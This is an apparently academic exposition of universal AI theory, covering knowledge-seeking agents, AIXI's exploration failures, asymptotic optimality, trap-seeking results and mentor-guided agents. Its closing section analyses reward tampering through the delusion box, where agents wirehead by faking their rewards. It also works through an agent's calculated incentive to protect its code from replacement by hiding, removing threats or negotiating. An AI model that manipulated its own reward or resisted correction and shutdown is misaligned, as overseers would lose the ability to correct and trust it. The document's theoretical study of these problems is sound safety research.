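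| Entropy-seeking | Deterministic and computable | Strong asymptotic optimality in expected surprise |
| Information-seeking | Deterministic and computable | Strong asymptotic optimality in expected information gain |
| Information-seeking | Computable, with or without chance | Off-policy prediction |

Optimality by the agent's own measure helps the designer only if that measure tracks learning. It does in a deterministic class, but not in the three-button device, where the entropy-seeking agent gets the highest possible expected surprise by flipping coin B forever.

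A convergence theorem also has to exclude agents whose horizon lets them postpone C forever, such as the agent that always looks ten steps ahead and weights each step equally. Discounting is one way to exclude them.

### From the agent's own policy to every other policy

Discounting also permits a short proof of off-policy prediction. Assume a countable class that contains μ, a discount factor γ below 1 and a prior with finite entropy H. Let gₖ be the information gain that the agent expects from step k once it has reached that step. The value of its policy at step t is

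Vₜ = E[ gₜ + γ·gₜ₊₁ + γ²·gₜ₊₂ + … ]

The proof starts by showing that Vₜ tends to zero. The expected gains over the agent's lifetime sum to at most H. The gain at step k has weight 1 in Vₖ, γ in Vₖ₋₁, γ² in Vₖ₋₂ and so on, so its total weight is at most 1/(1−γ). The expected sum of all the values is therefore at most H/(1−γ). Since this is finite and no value is negative, Vₜ tends to zero with probability 1 under the mixture. By dominance, the same holds in the true environment.

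Now take any other policy π that the agent could switch to. Its value is an average over the hypotheses, and no term in it is negative. The term for μ alone therefore cannot exceed the whole:

w(μ) · (discounted divergence of ξ from μ under π) ≤ value of π ≤ Vₜ

Here w(μ) is the current weight of μ. The second inequality holds because the agent follows the policy with the highest value. As Vₜ tends to zero, the product on the left must also tend to zero.

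It remains to show that the divergence shrinks and not the weight. If percepts come from μ, the average of 1/w(μ) after the next percept is

Σ μ(e) · ξ(e) / ( w(μ) · μ(e) ) ≤ 1/w(μ)

where the sum covers the percepts that are possible under μ. A positive quantity whose average never rises has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. If μ starts with a weight of 0.1, the chance that its weight ever falls to 0.001 is therefore at most 1 per cent. With probability 1 the weight stays above some positive number, so the divergence tends to zero under every policy.

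The same reasoning fails for the prediction-seeking agent. It also can't learn anything more by following its policy of pressing A, but pressing C would still give it 0.469 bits. Only an agent that always acts to learn the most can infer from its own lack of progress that there is little left to learn elsewhere.

The universal prior has infinite entropy, so the bound H/(1−γ) is infinite and doesn't help. If the number of possible percepts is finite, a merging argument can replace the first part of the proof. Under the agent's policy, the mixture merges with every hypothesis that keeps some weight, so these hypotheses' predictions under that policy converge. The expected gain then tends to zero, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

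### Hypotheses that no action can separate

The proof shows that predictions converge, but not that the weight of μ tends to 1. Suppose either of two internal circuits could make C show a 1, and the agent gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 on the hypothesis that C shows a 0. If the agent presses C and sees a 1, the first two weights rise to 2/3 and 1/3. Each later percept has the same probability under both circuits, so Bayes' rule keeps the weights at 2/3 and 1/3 forever.

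This does not harm prediction. The agent also expects to learn nothing from trying to tell the two apart, so it does not spend time trying. A designer could treat them as one hypothesis, and the agent would then have identified the environment as precisely as its actions allow.

The agent's own actions can also make hypotheses inseparable. If the agent destroys the device before pressing C, no remaining action can test what C would have shown, and the agent's weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem guarantees off-policy prediction only for actions still open to the agent from its current history.

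### The risk in testing everything

Strong asymptotic optimality has the same limitation. It compares the agent with the best policy from the same history, so an agent in a trap automatically meets the criterion because no policy could do better from there.

Orseau et al. prove that the information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, but how far it does so depends on its beliefs and on how much learning is at stake. Suppose the device has a lever that is equally likely to do nothing or to jam all three buttons permanently. The agent can find out which only by pulling it.

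Pulling the lever has an expected gain of 1 bit. As with the fuse, the agent presses C first. After that, by its own measure, it has nothing to lose by pulling the lever, so it does. More buttons to investigate would only delay this. The value of the agent's best policy can't tend to zero while the lever's effect is unknown, and the proof shows that it must tend to zero, so the agent must eventually pull the lever. An agent that is certain to learn what every available action does has to try the dangerous ones too, unless it can learn about them more safely.

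Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a related result for agents that work for an external reward. Under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every stochastically computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, construct a theoretical agent with such a guarantee for all computable probabilistic environments, given a bounded horizon. A designer who wants the agent to survive should therefore either require a weaker guarantee or remove the dangerous actions first.

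### How long learning takes

The theorems describe what happens in the limit, but not how soon. If the prior has finite entropy, the proof above also bounds the expected number of steps at which the value exceeds a given threshold. In the example of the two minerals, the entropy is 1 bit, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the values sum to at most 10 bits on average. The expected number of steps at which the value exceeds 0.1 bits is therefore at most 100.

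This is an average over the agent's own prior. In a particular environment with weight w(μ), the expected number can be up to 1/w(μ) times larger. If the weight is 2^(−100), the limit is about 10³² steps, which is too large to be useful in practice. With the universal prior, the calculation gives no limit.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) studies a reward-seeking agent that repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The paper also describes concrete convergence rates as "likely impossible" for such large classes of environments. In passive prediction, by contrast, the total error has a finite bound that depends on the complexity of μ. An agent must also find the actions that reveal its errors, and these may be available only after long sequences of other actions.

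### A true environment outside the class

The theorems assume that μ has a positive weight, which Leike calls the realizable case. For on-policy prediction, a slightly weaker assumption is enough. Suppose a learner considers only a fair coin, but the actual coin shows 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 and is fair afterwards. The learner's class does not contain this coin, but Blackwell and Dubins's condition still holds. The first 0 will arrive with probability 1, and the learner's predictions are correct from then on.

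If the coin stays loaded forever, the condition fails, because the share of 1s then tends to 2/3 with probability 1, an outcome that has probability 0 if the coin is fair.

A missing hypothesis harms an agent that seeks information more than it harms an observer. Suppose that C alternates between 1 and 0, but the agent still believes that it always shows the same bit. If the first press shows a 1, the agent becomes certain that C always shows 1, expects to learn nothing more from it, and has no reason to press it again. Its prediction for every second press is wrong, but an observer who had to watch C would see the error at the next step.

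If the agent happens to press C again, the result is a 0, to which its mixture gave probability zero. Bayes' rule then divides by zero, which leaves the agent's beliefs undefined. Leike warns that this can happen to any learner that gives probability zero to a finite sequence that could occur. Allowing a small probability of random errors in every hypothesis would prevent this and also give the agent some reason to press C more than once.

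The bound on the mixture's total surprise still holds when the true environment is outside the model class, but it covers only the percepts the agent receives, not those that other actions would have produced. A reward for learning depends on the agent's estimate of how much it does not know, and a missing hypothesis makes this estimate too low.

### An agent inside its environment

μ might lie outside the class if the environment contains agents as capable as the learner. The universal class contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. An ideal Bayesian agent is harder to compute than these environments, so an environment that includes a second such agent may fall outside the first agent's class. Each agent would then give zero weight to the environment containing the other, and the guarantee of merging would no longer apply.

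Game theorists say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to how the other players actually behave. Leike constructs a class that has this property and is still limit computable. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Where a fixed answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. In any unknown computable environment with several agents, agents that use Thompson sampling over this class approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy alone.

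This deals with other agents in the environment, but the learner is still outside it. In the standard set-up, the agent and its environment are connected only through actions and percepts. A physical agent also has a memory and a processor, which the environment can damage or change. After such a change, the agent may no longer update its beliefs by Bayes' rule or choose the best action, and the proof above assumes that it does both.

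*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* uses a universal mixture over programs that generate complete histories, including actions, rather than over environments that respond to actions. The agent predicts the next action and samples its own action from this prediction, without separately calculating the best plan. It has to learn a "counterfactual target action", the action that the world would have produced in its place. Hypotheses of this kind can treat the agent's behaviour as part of the world, but they also make a new kind of error possible.

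### Actions mistaken for evidence

Suppose a predictor learns from the records of an operator who knew C's bit. The operator pressed C whenever the bit was 1 and B whenever it was 0. In these records, the choice of button is excellent evidence about the bit.

Now the predictor takes over on a new device. It isn't given the bit, so it starts with the usual weights of 0.9 for a bit of 1 and 0.1 for a bit of 0. It presses B. If it updates on this press as it did on the operator's, the weight for a bit of 0 jumps from 0.1 to 1, even though the predictor chose the press itself and the result was only a coin flip. If it had pressed C, the weight for a bit of 1 would have risen from 0.9 to 1 instead.

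| Treatment of the agent's own press of B | Weight for "C's bit is 0" afterwards | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, like the operator's | 1 | 3.32 |
| As an intervention | 0.1 | 0 |

With an information-gain reward, the agent earns 3.32 bits for pressing B because of this mistake, although it has learned nothing. An agent that planned with these updates would choose B over C, even though pressing C would reveal the bit.

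*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* rules out the error by treating actions as interventions, so the agent updates its beliefs only on the world's responses to its actions. The agents in the theorems above already do this, because their hypotheses assign probabilities to the percepts that follow an action and never to the action itself. A system that learns from recorded behaviour and then acts needs to distinguish the recorded actions from its own. The operator's presses are evidence about the bit, because the operator knew it, but the system's own presses are not.

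### Computing a knowledge-seeking policy

The theorems concern ideal agents, so a designer also needs to know whether a computer could at least approximate one. Leike and Hutter show that it could for entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents with a finite horizon. For any ε > 0, both kinds of agent have a limit-computable policy whose value is within ε of the optimal value, which means a program can revise its provisional choices until they eventually settle on those of the policy.

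Leike and Hutter prove only a weaker bound for exactly optimal policies. Such a policy is limit computable for a machine that also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any program will ever stop. (Logicians call this level Δ⁰₃, and ordinary limit computability Δ⁰₂.) They leave open whether the bound can be improved, but expect that it can't. Leike answers the corresponding question for AIXI by proving that it is not limit computable, although nearly optimal versions of it are.

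When experiments are tied, a program may never settle on an exactly optimal policy, even though it can settle on a nearly optimal one. Suppose two experiments appear to be worth about 1 bit each. The program's estimates of their values converge, but the lead may keep switching, with first one ahead at 1.001 bits and then the other. If the program always chooses the experiment with the higher estimate, its choice may never settle. If it is allowed to choose an experiment worth up to 0.1 bits less than the best, it can keep its current choice until the other looks better by at least 0.05 bits. Once the estimates are accurate enough, it stops switching.

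This tolerance weakens the guarantee of off-policy prediction. An agent that is always within ε of the best value can leave up to ε bits of expected gain uncollected forever. By the inequality in the proof, its prediction error for an untaken policy can remain as large as ε/w(μ), where w(μ) is the weight the agent still gives the true environment μ.

This error is small when the agent considers the truth likely, but it can be large when the agent considers it unlikely. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.999 to C's bit being 1. Pressing C then has an expected gain of only 0.011 bits, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.02 bits may never press it. If it never does and the bit is 0, the agent will be almost completely wrong about C for as long as it runs. A small enough tolerance would make it press C, but with any fixed tolerance the agent may never look for some improbable truths.

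## Combining a reward for learning with a reward for a task

To get a task done, the designer has to bring back a reward that arrives with the percept, which also brings back the conflict between collecting reward and exploring. AIXI values information as a means to later reward, but Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that Orseau showed it eventually stops exploring. They say this result refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI's average performance would approach the best possible in every computable environment.

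### Why AIXI stops exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) illustrate the failure with a small example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action always gives 0, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The value of a plan is the weighted average of its rewards, with each step weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before, so taking the safe action forever has a value of 0.5.

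At step 0, the risky action succeeds with probability 1/4. Trying it once, and returning to the safe action if it fails, has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent explores at first.

Suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. In that case another attempt is worth at most 0.45, because the agent gives up one step's reward. Any plan that starts with another attempt is therefore worth at most

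102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5 and stays there because the agent learns nothing from the safe action, so it never tries the risky one again. By the same calculation, a failure as early as step 9 is enough to stop it from trying again. If the risky action starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent misses half the available reward from then on.

The agent's decision is right given its beliefs, so better planning would not help. A fixed bonus for information would not help either. With a bonus of 1 per bit, another attempt after step 100 would earn at most 0.079. A single step has only a tenth of the total weight, so the bonus would raise the value of 0.455 by about 0.008, which is too little to change the decision.

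### The dogmatic prior

In the example, the agent gave up after some evidence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct priors under which AIXI never explores at all. They start from any computable policy π, however foolish, and any universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. At the first deviation, ν switches to a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new mixture is

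ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is as universal as ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to every percept, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. The agent's belief in the threat stays at 1/(1+ε), or about 0.99 if ε is 0.01. Deviating is worth nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 if it is not, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. The agent therefore obeys π as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.01. For example, it keeps following a π that earns 0.02 per step even if another action would earn 1.

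Leike later adapted the construction to classes that do not contain the mixture. He gave each environment a twin that punishes deviation and moved most of the environment's weight to the twin, so a designer can't avoid the problem by leaving ν out of the class.

An unlucky choice of reference machine causes a passive predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no comparable protection. For every computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI perform almost exactly like that policy in every environment. This also undermines the common description of AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible. That description relies on a measure that averages an agent's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. With a suitably chosen prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score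 close to the maximum.

### Would an information-seeking agent obey?

Suppose an information-seeking agent has the same prior, and a single deviation would show whether the threat is real. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the expected information gain is about 0.08 bits, so the agent has a reason to deviate that AIXI lacks.

The agent also has a reason to wait, as with the fuse, because deviating has a 99 per cent chance of landing it in hell, where there is nothing left to learn. A policy can give a reward of 0.02 per step forever, but the information it offers runs out. The agent tests the threat once the expected information gain from following π has fallen far enough. Making ε smaller only delays the test, which is still worth about 0.00002 bits when ε is one in a million.

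The dogmatic prior can therefore control an information-seeking agent only temporarily, unless the agent's lifetime is short. The agent would eventually test the threat whether or not it is true, and if it is true, the agent would end up in hell.

Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes both AIXI and some knowledge-seeking agents indifferent between all actions if they have a fixed lifetime of m steps. The reference machine first reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions, so the agent expects the same percepts with the same probabilities whatever it does. AIXI therefore has no reason to prefer any action. Neither does an entropy-seeking agent, because its reward depends only on these probabilities. An information-seeking agent whose hypotheses are individual programs is also indifferent, because those programs are deterministic. The construction fails if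 the agent lives longer than m steps.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Since any prior might be a bad one, researchers looked for a standard that does not depend on the prior. One is strong asymptotic optimality, now measured in the task's reward. It requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to tend to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to zero.

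Suppose one lever gives a reward with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. Strong optimality requires the agent's probability of pulling the better lever to tend to 1. Weak optimality requires only that the share of pulls on the better lever tends to 1, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps with mistakes tends to 0.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* uses a third version, optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap to tend to zero. This version does not imply the weak one. For example, an agent could divide its life into periods, each twice as long as the one before, and pull the worse lever throughout the k-th period with probability 1/k. The expected gap then tends to zero, but bad periods keep recurring because the sum of 1/k is infinite. By the time each bad period ends, it has taken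 up about half of the agent's life so far.

### What no deterministic policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that even when environments are limited to deterministic computable ones, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all of them. This holds for any computable discounting.

Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the agent can go up for a reward of 0.5 or down for a reward of 0. If a policy goes down three times in a row, its value at the start of that run is at most 0.365, well below 0.5, so there must be a step T after which a strongly optimal policy never does this again.

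A second environment differs from the first only after T, when three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for the third down and every later one. The policy receives the same percepts as before, so it takes the same actions and never unlocks this reward. Its value is at most 0.5, while going for the reward has value 0.81. The policy is therefore not strongly optimal in the second environment, which is also computable.

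A computable policy can't even be weakly optimal. In the proof, which resembles Putnam's argument about prediction, an environment runs a copy of the policy and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses.

The horizon matters too. If step k has a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies at step 2t or later, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. To find rewards that far ahead, it would have to explore for periods as long as its life so far, which would take up too large a share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under this discounting. For geometric discounting, where the horizon stays constant, they construct a deterministic policy that is weakly optimal. This policy usually acts as if the true environment is the first one on a list that fits its history, but it also explores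 in bursts that become longer and rarer.

### Three agents that explore enough

Later designs base their exploration on the agent's beliefs, and all assume that the true environment is in the class with a positive weight.

| Agent | Rule | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Seek information for one effective horizon whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold; otherwise act like AIXI | Weak asymptotic optimality | Prior with finite entropy; threshold that shrinks to zero |
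| Thompson sampling | Draw a hypothesis according to current beliefs, follow its best policy for one effective horizon, and draw again | Asymptotic optimality in mean | Countable class; discount weights with a finite sum |
| Inq | At each step, explore with a probability proportional to the expected gain; otherwise act like AIXI | Strong asymptotic optimality | Prior with finite entropy; bounded horizon |

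BayesExp, as Aslanides describes it, tracks two values, the reward it expects from acting like AIXI and the information it expects from acting like a knowledge-seeking agent. In the example with the risky action, the attempt at step 100 fails, but by step 200 another attempt has an expected gain of 0.044 bits, because the action may have started to yield reward since then. The gain keeps rising and the threshold keeps falling while the agent waits, so BayesExp would eventually try again.

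The finite entropy of the prior limits this exploration. If each burst has an expected gain of at least 0.1 bits and the prior has an entropy of 10 bits, the agent expects at most 100 bursts. Between bursts, the agent has little left to learn about any course of action, so acting like AIXI is close to optimal. The negative results still apply and rule out a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age.

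The universal prior fails the condition because its entropy is infinite. For Inq, Cohen and colleagues make the entropy finite by using weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+δ)) instead, where δ is a small positive number. With δ at 0.1, a 100-bit hypothesis gets the weight a 110-bit one would otherwise have.

Thompson sampling needs no such change and never calculates an information gain. It explores because it sometimes draws an unlikely hypothesis. Under the dogmatic prior with ε at 0.01, about one draw in 101 is a hypothesis without the threat. If the best policy under that hypothesis differs from π, the agent deviates from π. False hypotheses that predict high rewards lose weight once the agent has acted on them.

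The agent has to follow each hypothesis it draws for a while. If it gives a weight of 0.1 to the hypothesis that going down three times in a row unlocks a prize, and all its other hypotheses recommend going up, it goes for the prize after one draw in ten. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, the probability of making all three moves in a row would be only one in a thousand.

The Thompson sampling paper also proves a bound on regret, which is how much less total reward the agent gets than if it had followed the best policy from the start. Regret grows more slowly than time if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets certain conditions. Leike points out that no agent can guarantee this in an environment with traps, since one early mistake may reduce its reward at every later step.

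### How Inq avoids the negative result

Inq plans "expeditions" of every length, each designed to gain as much information as possible. At every step it may take the next action of an expedition, with a probability that rises with the expedition's expected information gain. It never commits to finishing one, so completing a ten-step expedition takes ten separate random decisions.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does not apply to Inq, because Inq's policy is random. A deterministic policy that keeps exploring must repeatedly reach steps where it is certain to begin a run of exploration that loses reward, and its value drops at each of those steps. A random policy can keep exploring while making exploration less and less likely.

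In the environment with up and down, suppose that the agent goes down at step t with probability t^(−1/3), independently of its other choices. At step one million, this probability is 0.01, which lowers the agent's value by about 0.005, and the loss continues to shrink. The probability of three downs in a row is about 1/t. Because the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, such runs keep occurring, and the agent will find the prize if there is one.

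A fixed schedule like this works only in simple environments. Suppose a lever does something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that pulls it with probability 1/t will, on average, pull it at those steps about once in its whole life, and may never do so. A schedule that decays more slowly would still miss rarer opportunities. Inq's probability of exploring depends on what remains to be learned, so it does not fall merely because time has passed.

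The proof shows that Inq's exploration probability tends to zero, since a prior with finite entropy offers only a finite amount of information. Inq's predictions for any course of action over a fixed number of steps then become correct. The horizon must be bounded, as it is under geometric discounting, so that these predictions cover nearly all of the discounted future reward.

### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

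An agent that is already in a trap counts as optimal by these standards. Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem goes deeper, because an agent that meets the standard will seek out the trap. They make two assumptions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
- In the true environment, the agent's value never approaches the maximum, so it never reaches a state of near-perfect reward forever. They call this the No Heaven Assumption.

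The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent keeps trying everything. Suppose the agent has carried out a plan 1,000 times and never does so again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the 1,001st attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. Because the agent never makes that attempt, it can't tell the two environments apart, so it would miss that reward in the second one and fail to be optimal there. It must therefore try a 1,001st time, and the same argument applies to every later attempt.

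Suppose some plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, and the agent can always recognise another opportunity to carry it out. The probability of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.00004, and the agent would make infinitely many if the opportunities never ended. With probability 1, it is therefore either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world an agent that cannot reach any means of destroying itself can do very little. They prove the same result for weakly optimal agents when the opportunities arise at a lasting share of all steps. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even in environments where the agent could reach heaven.

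The result depends on requiring the agent to do well in every computable environment, including absurd ones that reward the 1,001st leap from a cliff. A designer can avoid the theorem by excluding such environments, but has to know which ones are absurd. The theorem also doesn't specify when the destruction happens, and it may come very late. Even so, the theorem changes how AIXI's failure looks. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and accepting that he might be missing something by never testing it.

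### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Their alternative agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It usually acts like AIXI, but sometimes it lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action. It learns about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more:

probability of deferring = Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min(1, η·G(m,k)/m)

G(m,k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor. The sum covers every length m and every k from 0 to m−1, and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The factors in front add up to 1, so the result is always a valid probability.

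Cohen and colleagues assume a bounded horizon, priors with finite entropy, and classes that contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy. They prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since an agent with a poor mentor can meet it while still performing poorly.

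The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it can still fall into a trap while pursuing reward. The theorem allows this because it compares Mentee with a mentor taking over from the same history, who could not get out of the trap either. When a mentor can recognise dangerous actions as they come up, Cohen and colleagues prefer to let the mentor block them. Mentee is meant for dangers that a mentor avoids without being able to recognise them, for example because they involve long and unfamiliar series of actions.

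They tested the idea in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some cells dispensed a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and others were traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps, while the other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The test shows that the method can work when the mentor knows every danger, but a human mentor in an unfamiliar environment would not know them all.

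### Predicting returns instead of percepts

Every agent so far predicts percepts and uses these predictions to plan. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduce AIQI, an agent with no model of the environment. For each action it could take now, AIQI predicts its own return, the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps. Its hypotheses are rules for predicting returns, and it averages over them as a Bayesian mixture does. With a small fixed probability τ it chooses an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted return.

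Learning from returns is delayed because the return from step t is available only H steps later. Kim and Lee therefore use N predictors in rotation, with N at least H. Each predictor handles every N-th step, so the return from its last step is available before it makes its next prediction.

For any tolerance ε, AIQI can provably be set up so that with probability 1 its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof has AIQI act at random at most once in 1,000 steps, round returns down to the nearest thousandth, look 66 steps ahead and use 104 predictors. AIQI's value also comes within ε of AIXI's when both are calculated under AIXI's own mixture.

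The main condition is that the predictors include the true probabilities of AIQI's returns, which is called a grain of truth. Those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictors, so the class of predictors must contain a description of the agent itself. Kim and Lee meet the condition with a reflective oracle. The guarantee also covers only learning from the agent's own behaviour. If AIQI learns from the history of another policy, it predicts what each action would earn if that policy took over afterwards, and it may choose badly. AIXI does not have this weakness when some policy can succeed from such a history.

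Random exploration is enough here because its rate never falls and the theorem allows a permanent loss, but it can be extremely slow. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI goes down by chance with probability 0.0005 on each step, so doing this three times in a row takes about eight billion steps on average. Kim and Lee suggest studying AIQI with the exploration of a knowledge-seeking agent instead.

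The fixed rate also leaves AIQI exposed to traps. If a series of actions leads into a trap and the opportunity to take them keeps recurring, AIQI will eventually do so by chance. BayesExp and Inq explore less as they learn, but AIQI keeps taking random actions even when it has nothing left to learn from them.

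## Checking whether the reward can be manipulated

The theorems above assume that percepts reach the agent exactly as the environment produced them. But a capable agent might change its own sensor readings and collect reward without doing what the designer wanted, and someone else who controls its inputs might use them to control the agent. Even if nobody alters the inputs, the prior might contain hypotheses that steer the agent's predictions. A reward that resists tampering by the agent can still leave it open to the other two problems, so the designer has to check for all three.

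### The delusion box

In a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, a "delusion box" lets the agent rewrite its own observations. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program d to the box. The inner environment returns an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). Initially, the box passes observations on unchanged. The agent does not know at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think that it does.

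The box stands for any shortcut between an agent and its reward, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. Some shortcuts need no tampering. For example, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn to drive in circles.

Ring and Orseau ask what each of their four agents would do with the box. The reward-seeking agent can program it to show a reward of 1 at every step. If P is the probability that the box exists, this plan is worth at least P per step. Let r be the average reward without the box. An agent that leaves the box alone can expect at most r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it will use the box at the latest when

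P > P·r + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r)

For r = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds, and for r = 0.9 it is about 0.91. The calculation assumes that the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box, which raises the threshold. If the agent would earn only 0.5 there too, it would use the box as soon as P exceeded one half. This behaviour is usually called wireheading. Aslanides, whose software includes a demonstration of it, calls it almost by definition the most rational choice for an agent that maximises reward.

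The goal-seeking agent judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It therefore uses the box if faking the right observations is faster than actually reaching the goal. If faking takes three steps and reaching the goal takes ten, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128.

For the prediction-seeking agent, the box is a dark room that is always available. The agent can program it to show the same observation forever and predict every one correctly. It also learns that a box exists long before it learns the true environment. Suppose the hypotheses with a box have a combined weight of 1/8, while the true environment has a weight of 2^(−100). Each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so about three errors are enough to convince the agent that there is a box, but learning the true environment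 could take about 100.

The reward-seeking agent can rewrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, which means they no longer observe the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility when its history is less probable under its prior. All the hypotheses that include a delusion box predict the same output from the agent's own program, so observing that output can't rule any of them out. To rule out more hypotheses, the agent has to observe the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, and that it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed.

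Ring and Orseau call their results "statements", support them with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an ideal version that already knows the true environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly, but they do not prove it.

### A box that can flip coins

In this thought experiment, the box runs a program that the agent wrote, so the agent can work out what the box will do to any observation. Ring and Orseau do not consider a box that can also produce truly random bits, but the agents' definitions are enough to work out what would happen with one.

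The original knowledge-seeking agent would be vulnerable to noise because all its hypotheses are deterministic. It would treat random bits as entries in an endless hidden list, and each bit would refute hypotheses holding about half of the remaining weight. If the inner environment offered less surprise per step, the agent would prefer to watch the noise.

The example for the later agents is again the mineral detector, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The table shows the reward for its first reading under different settings of the box.

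| What the box does to the reading | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes it on | 1 | 0.278 |
| Always reverses it | 1 | 0.278 |
| Reverses it at random one time in ten | 1 | 0.173 |
| Replaces it with a coin flip | 1 | 0 |
| Replaces it with "first mineral" | 0 | 0 |

The entropy-seeking agent is at first indifferent between a real reading and a coin flip. After one real reading, a second reading is less surprising than a coin flip, so the agent switches to coin flips and keeps choosing them.

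The information-seeking agent gains nothing from the box. By the data processing inequality, processing a signal cannot make it more informative about its source. The agent might reverse every reading, since it could still work out the originals, but it has no reason to destroy information. This argument also applies to agents that are still learning, as long as they know what the box does. If the agent did not know whether the box's coin was fair, it would study the coin for a while and then lose interest, as with button B.

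### When the code can change

In a second version of the thought experiment, Ring and Orseau make the agent's code part of the environment. The agent's action includes a proposal for its next program, and the environment decides which program runs. The agent is mortal in the sense that a change to its code can stop it from pursuing its reward.

They compare each agent with a survival agent, which gets a reward of 1 at every step on which its original code is intact. Suppose the only alternative code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can then get a reward of 1 as long as its code survives and 0 otherwise, so its best policy is the same as the survival agent's.

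The agent has a strong incentive to protect itself. If its code has a 1 per cent chance of being permanently replaced at each step, its expected total reward over 1,000 steps is about 99. Reducing the risk to 0.1 per cent raises this to about 632. The agent no longer has to work for its reward, so it can devote all its other actions to protecting itself.

To survive, the prediction-seeking agent needs information about threats, but collecting it means making prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might instead pursue the real goal if that is less dangerous.

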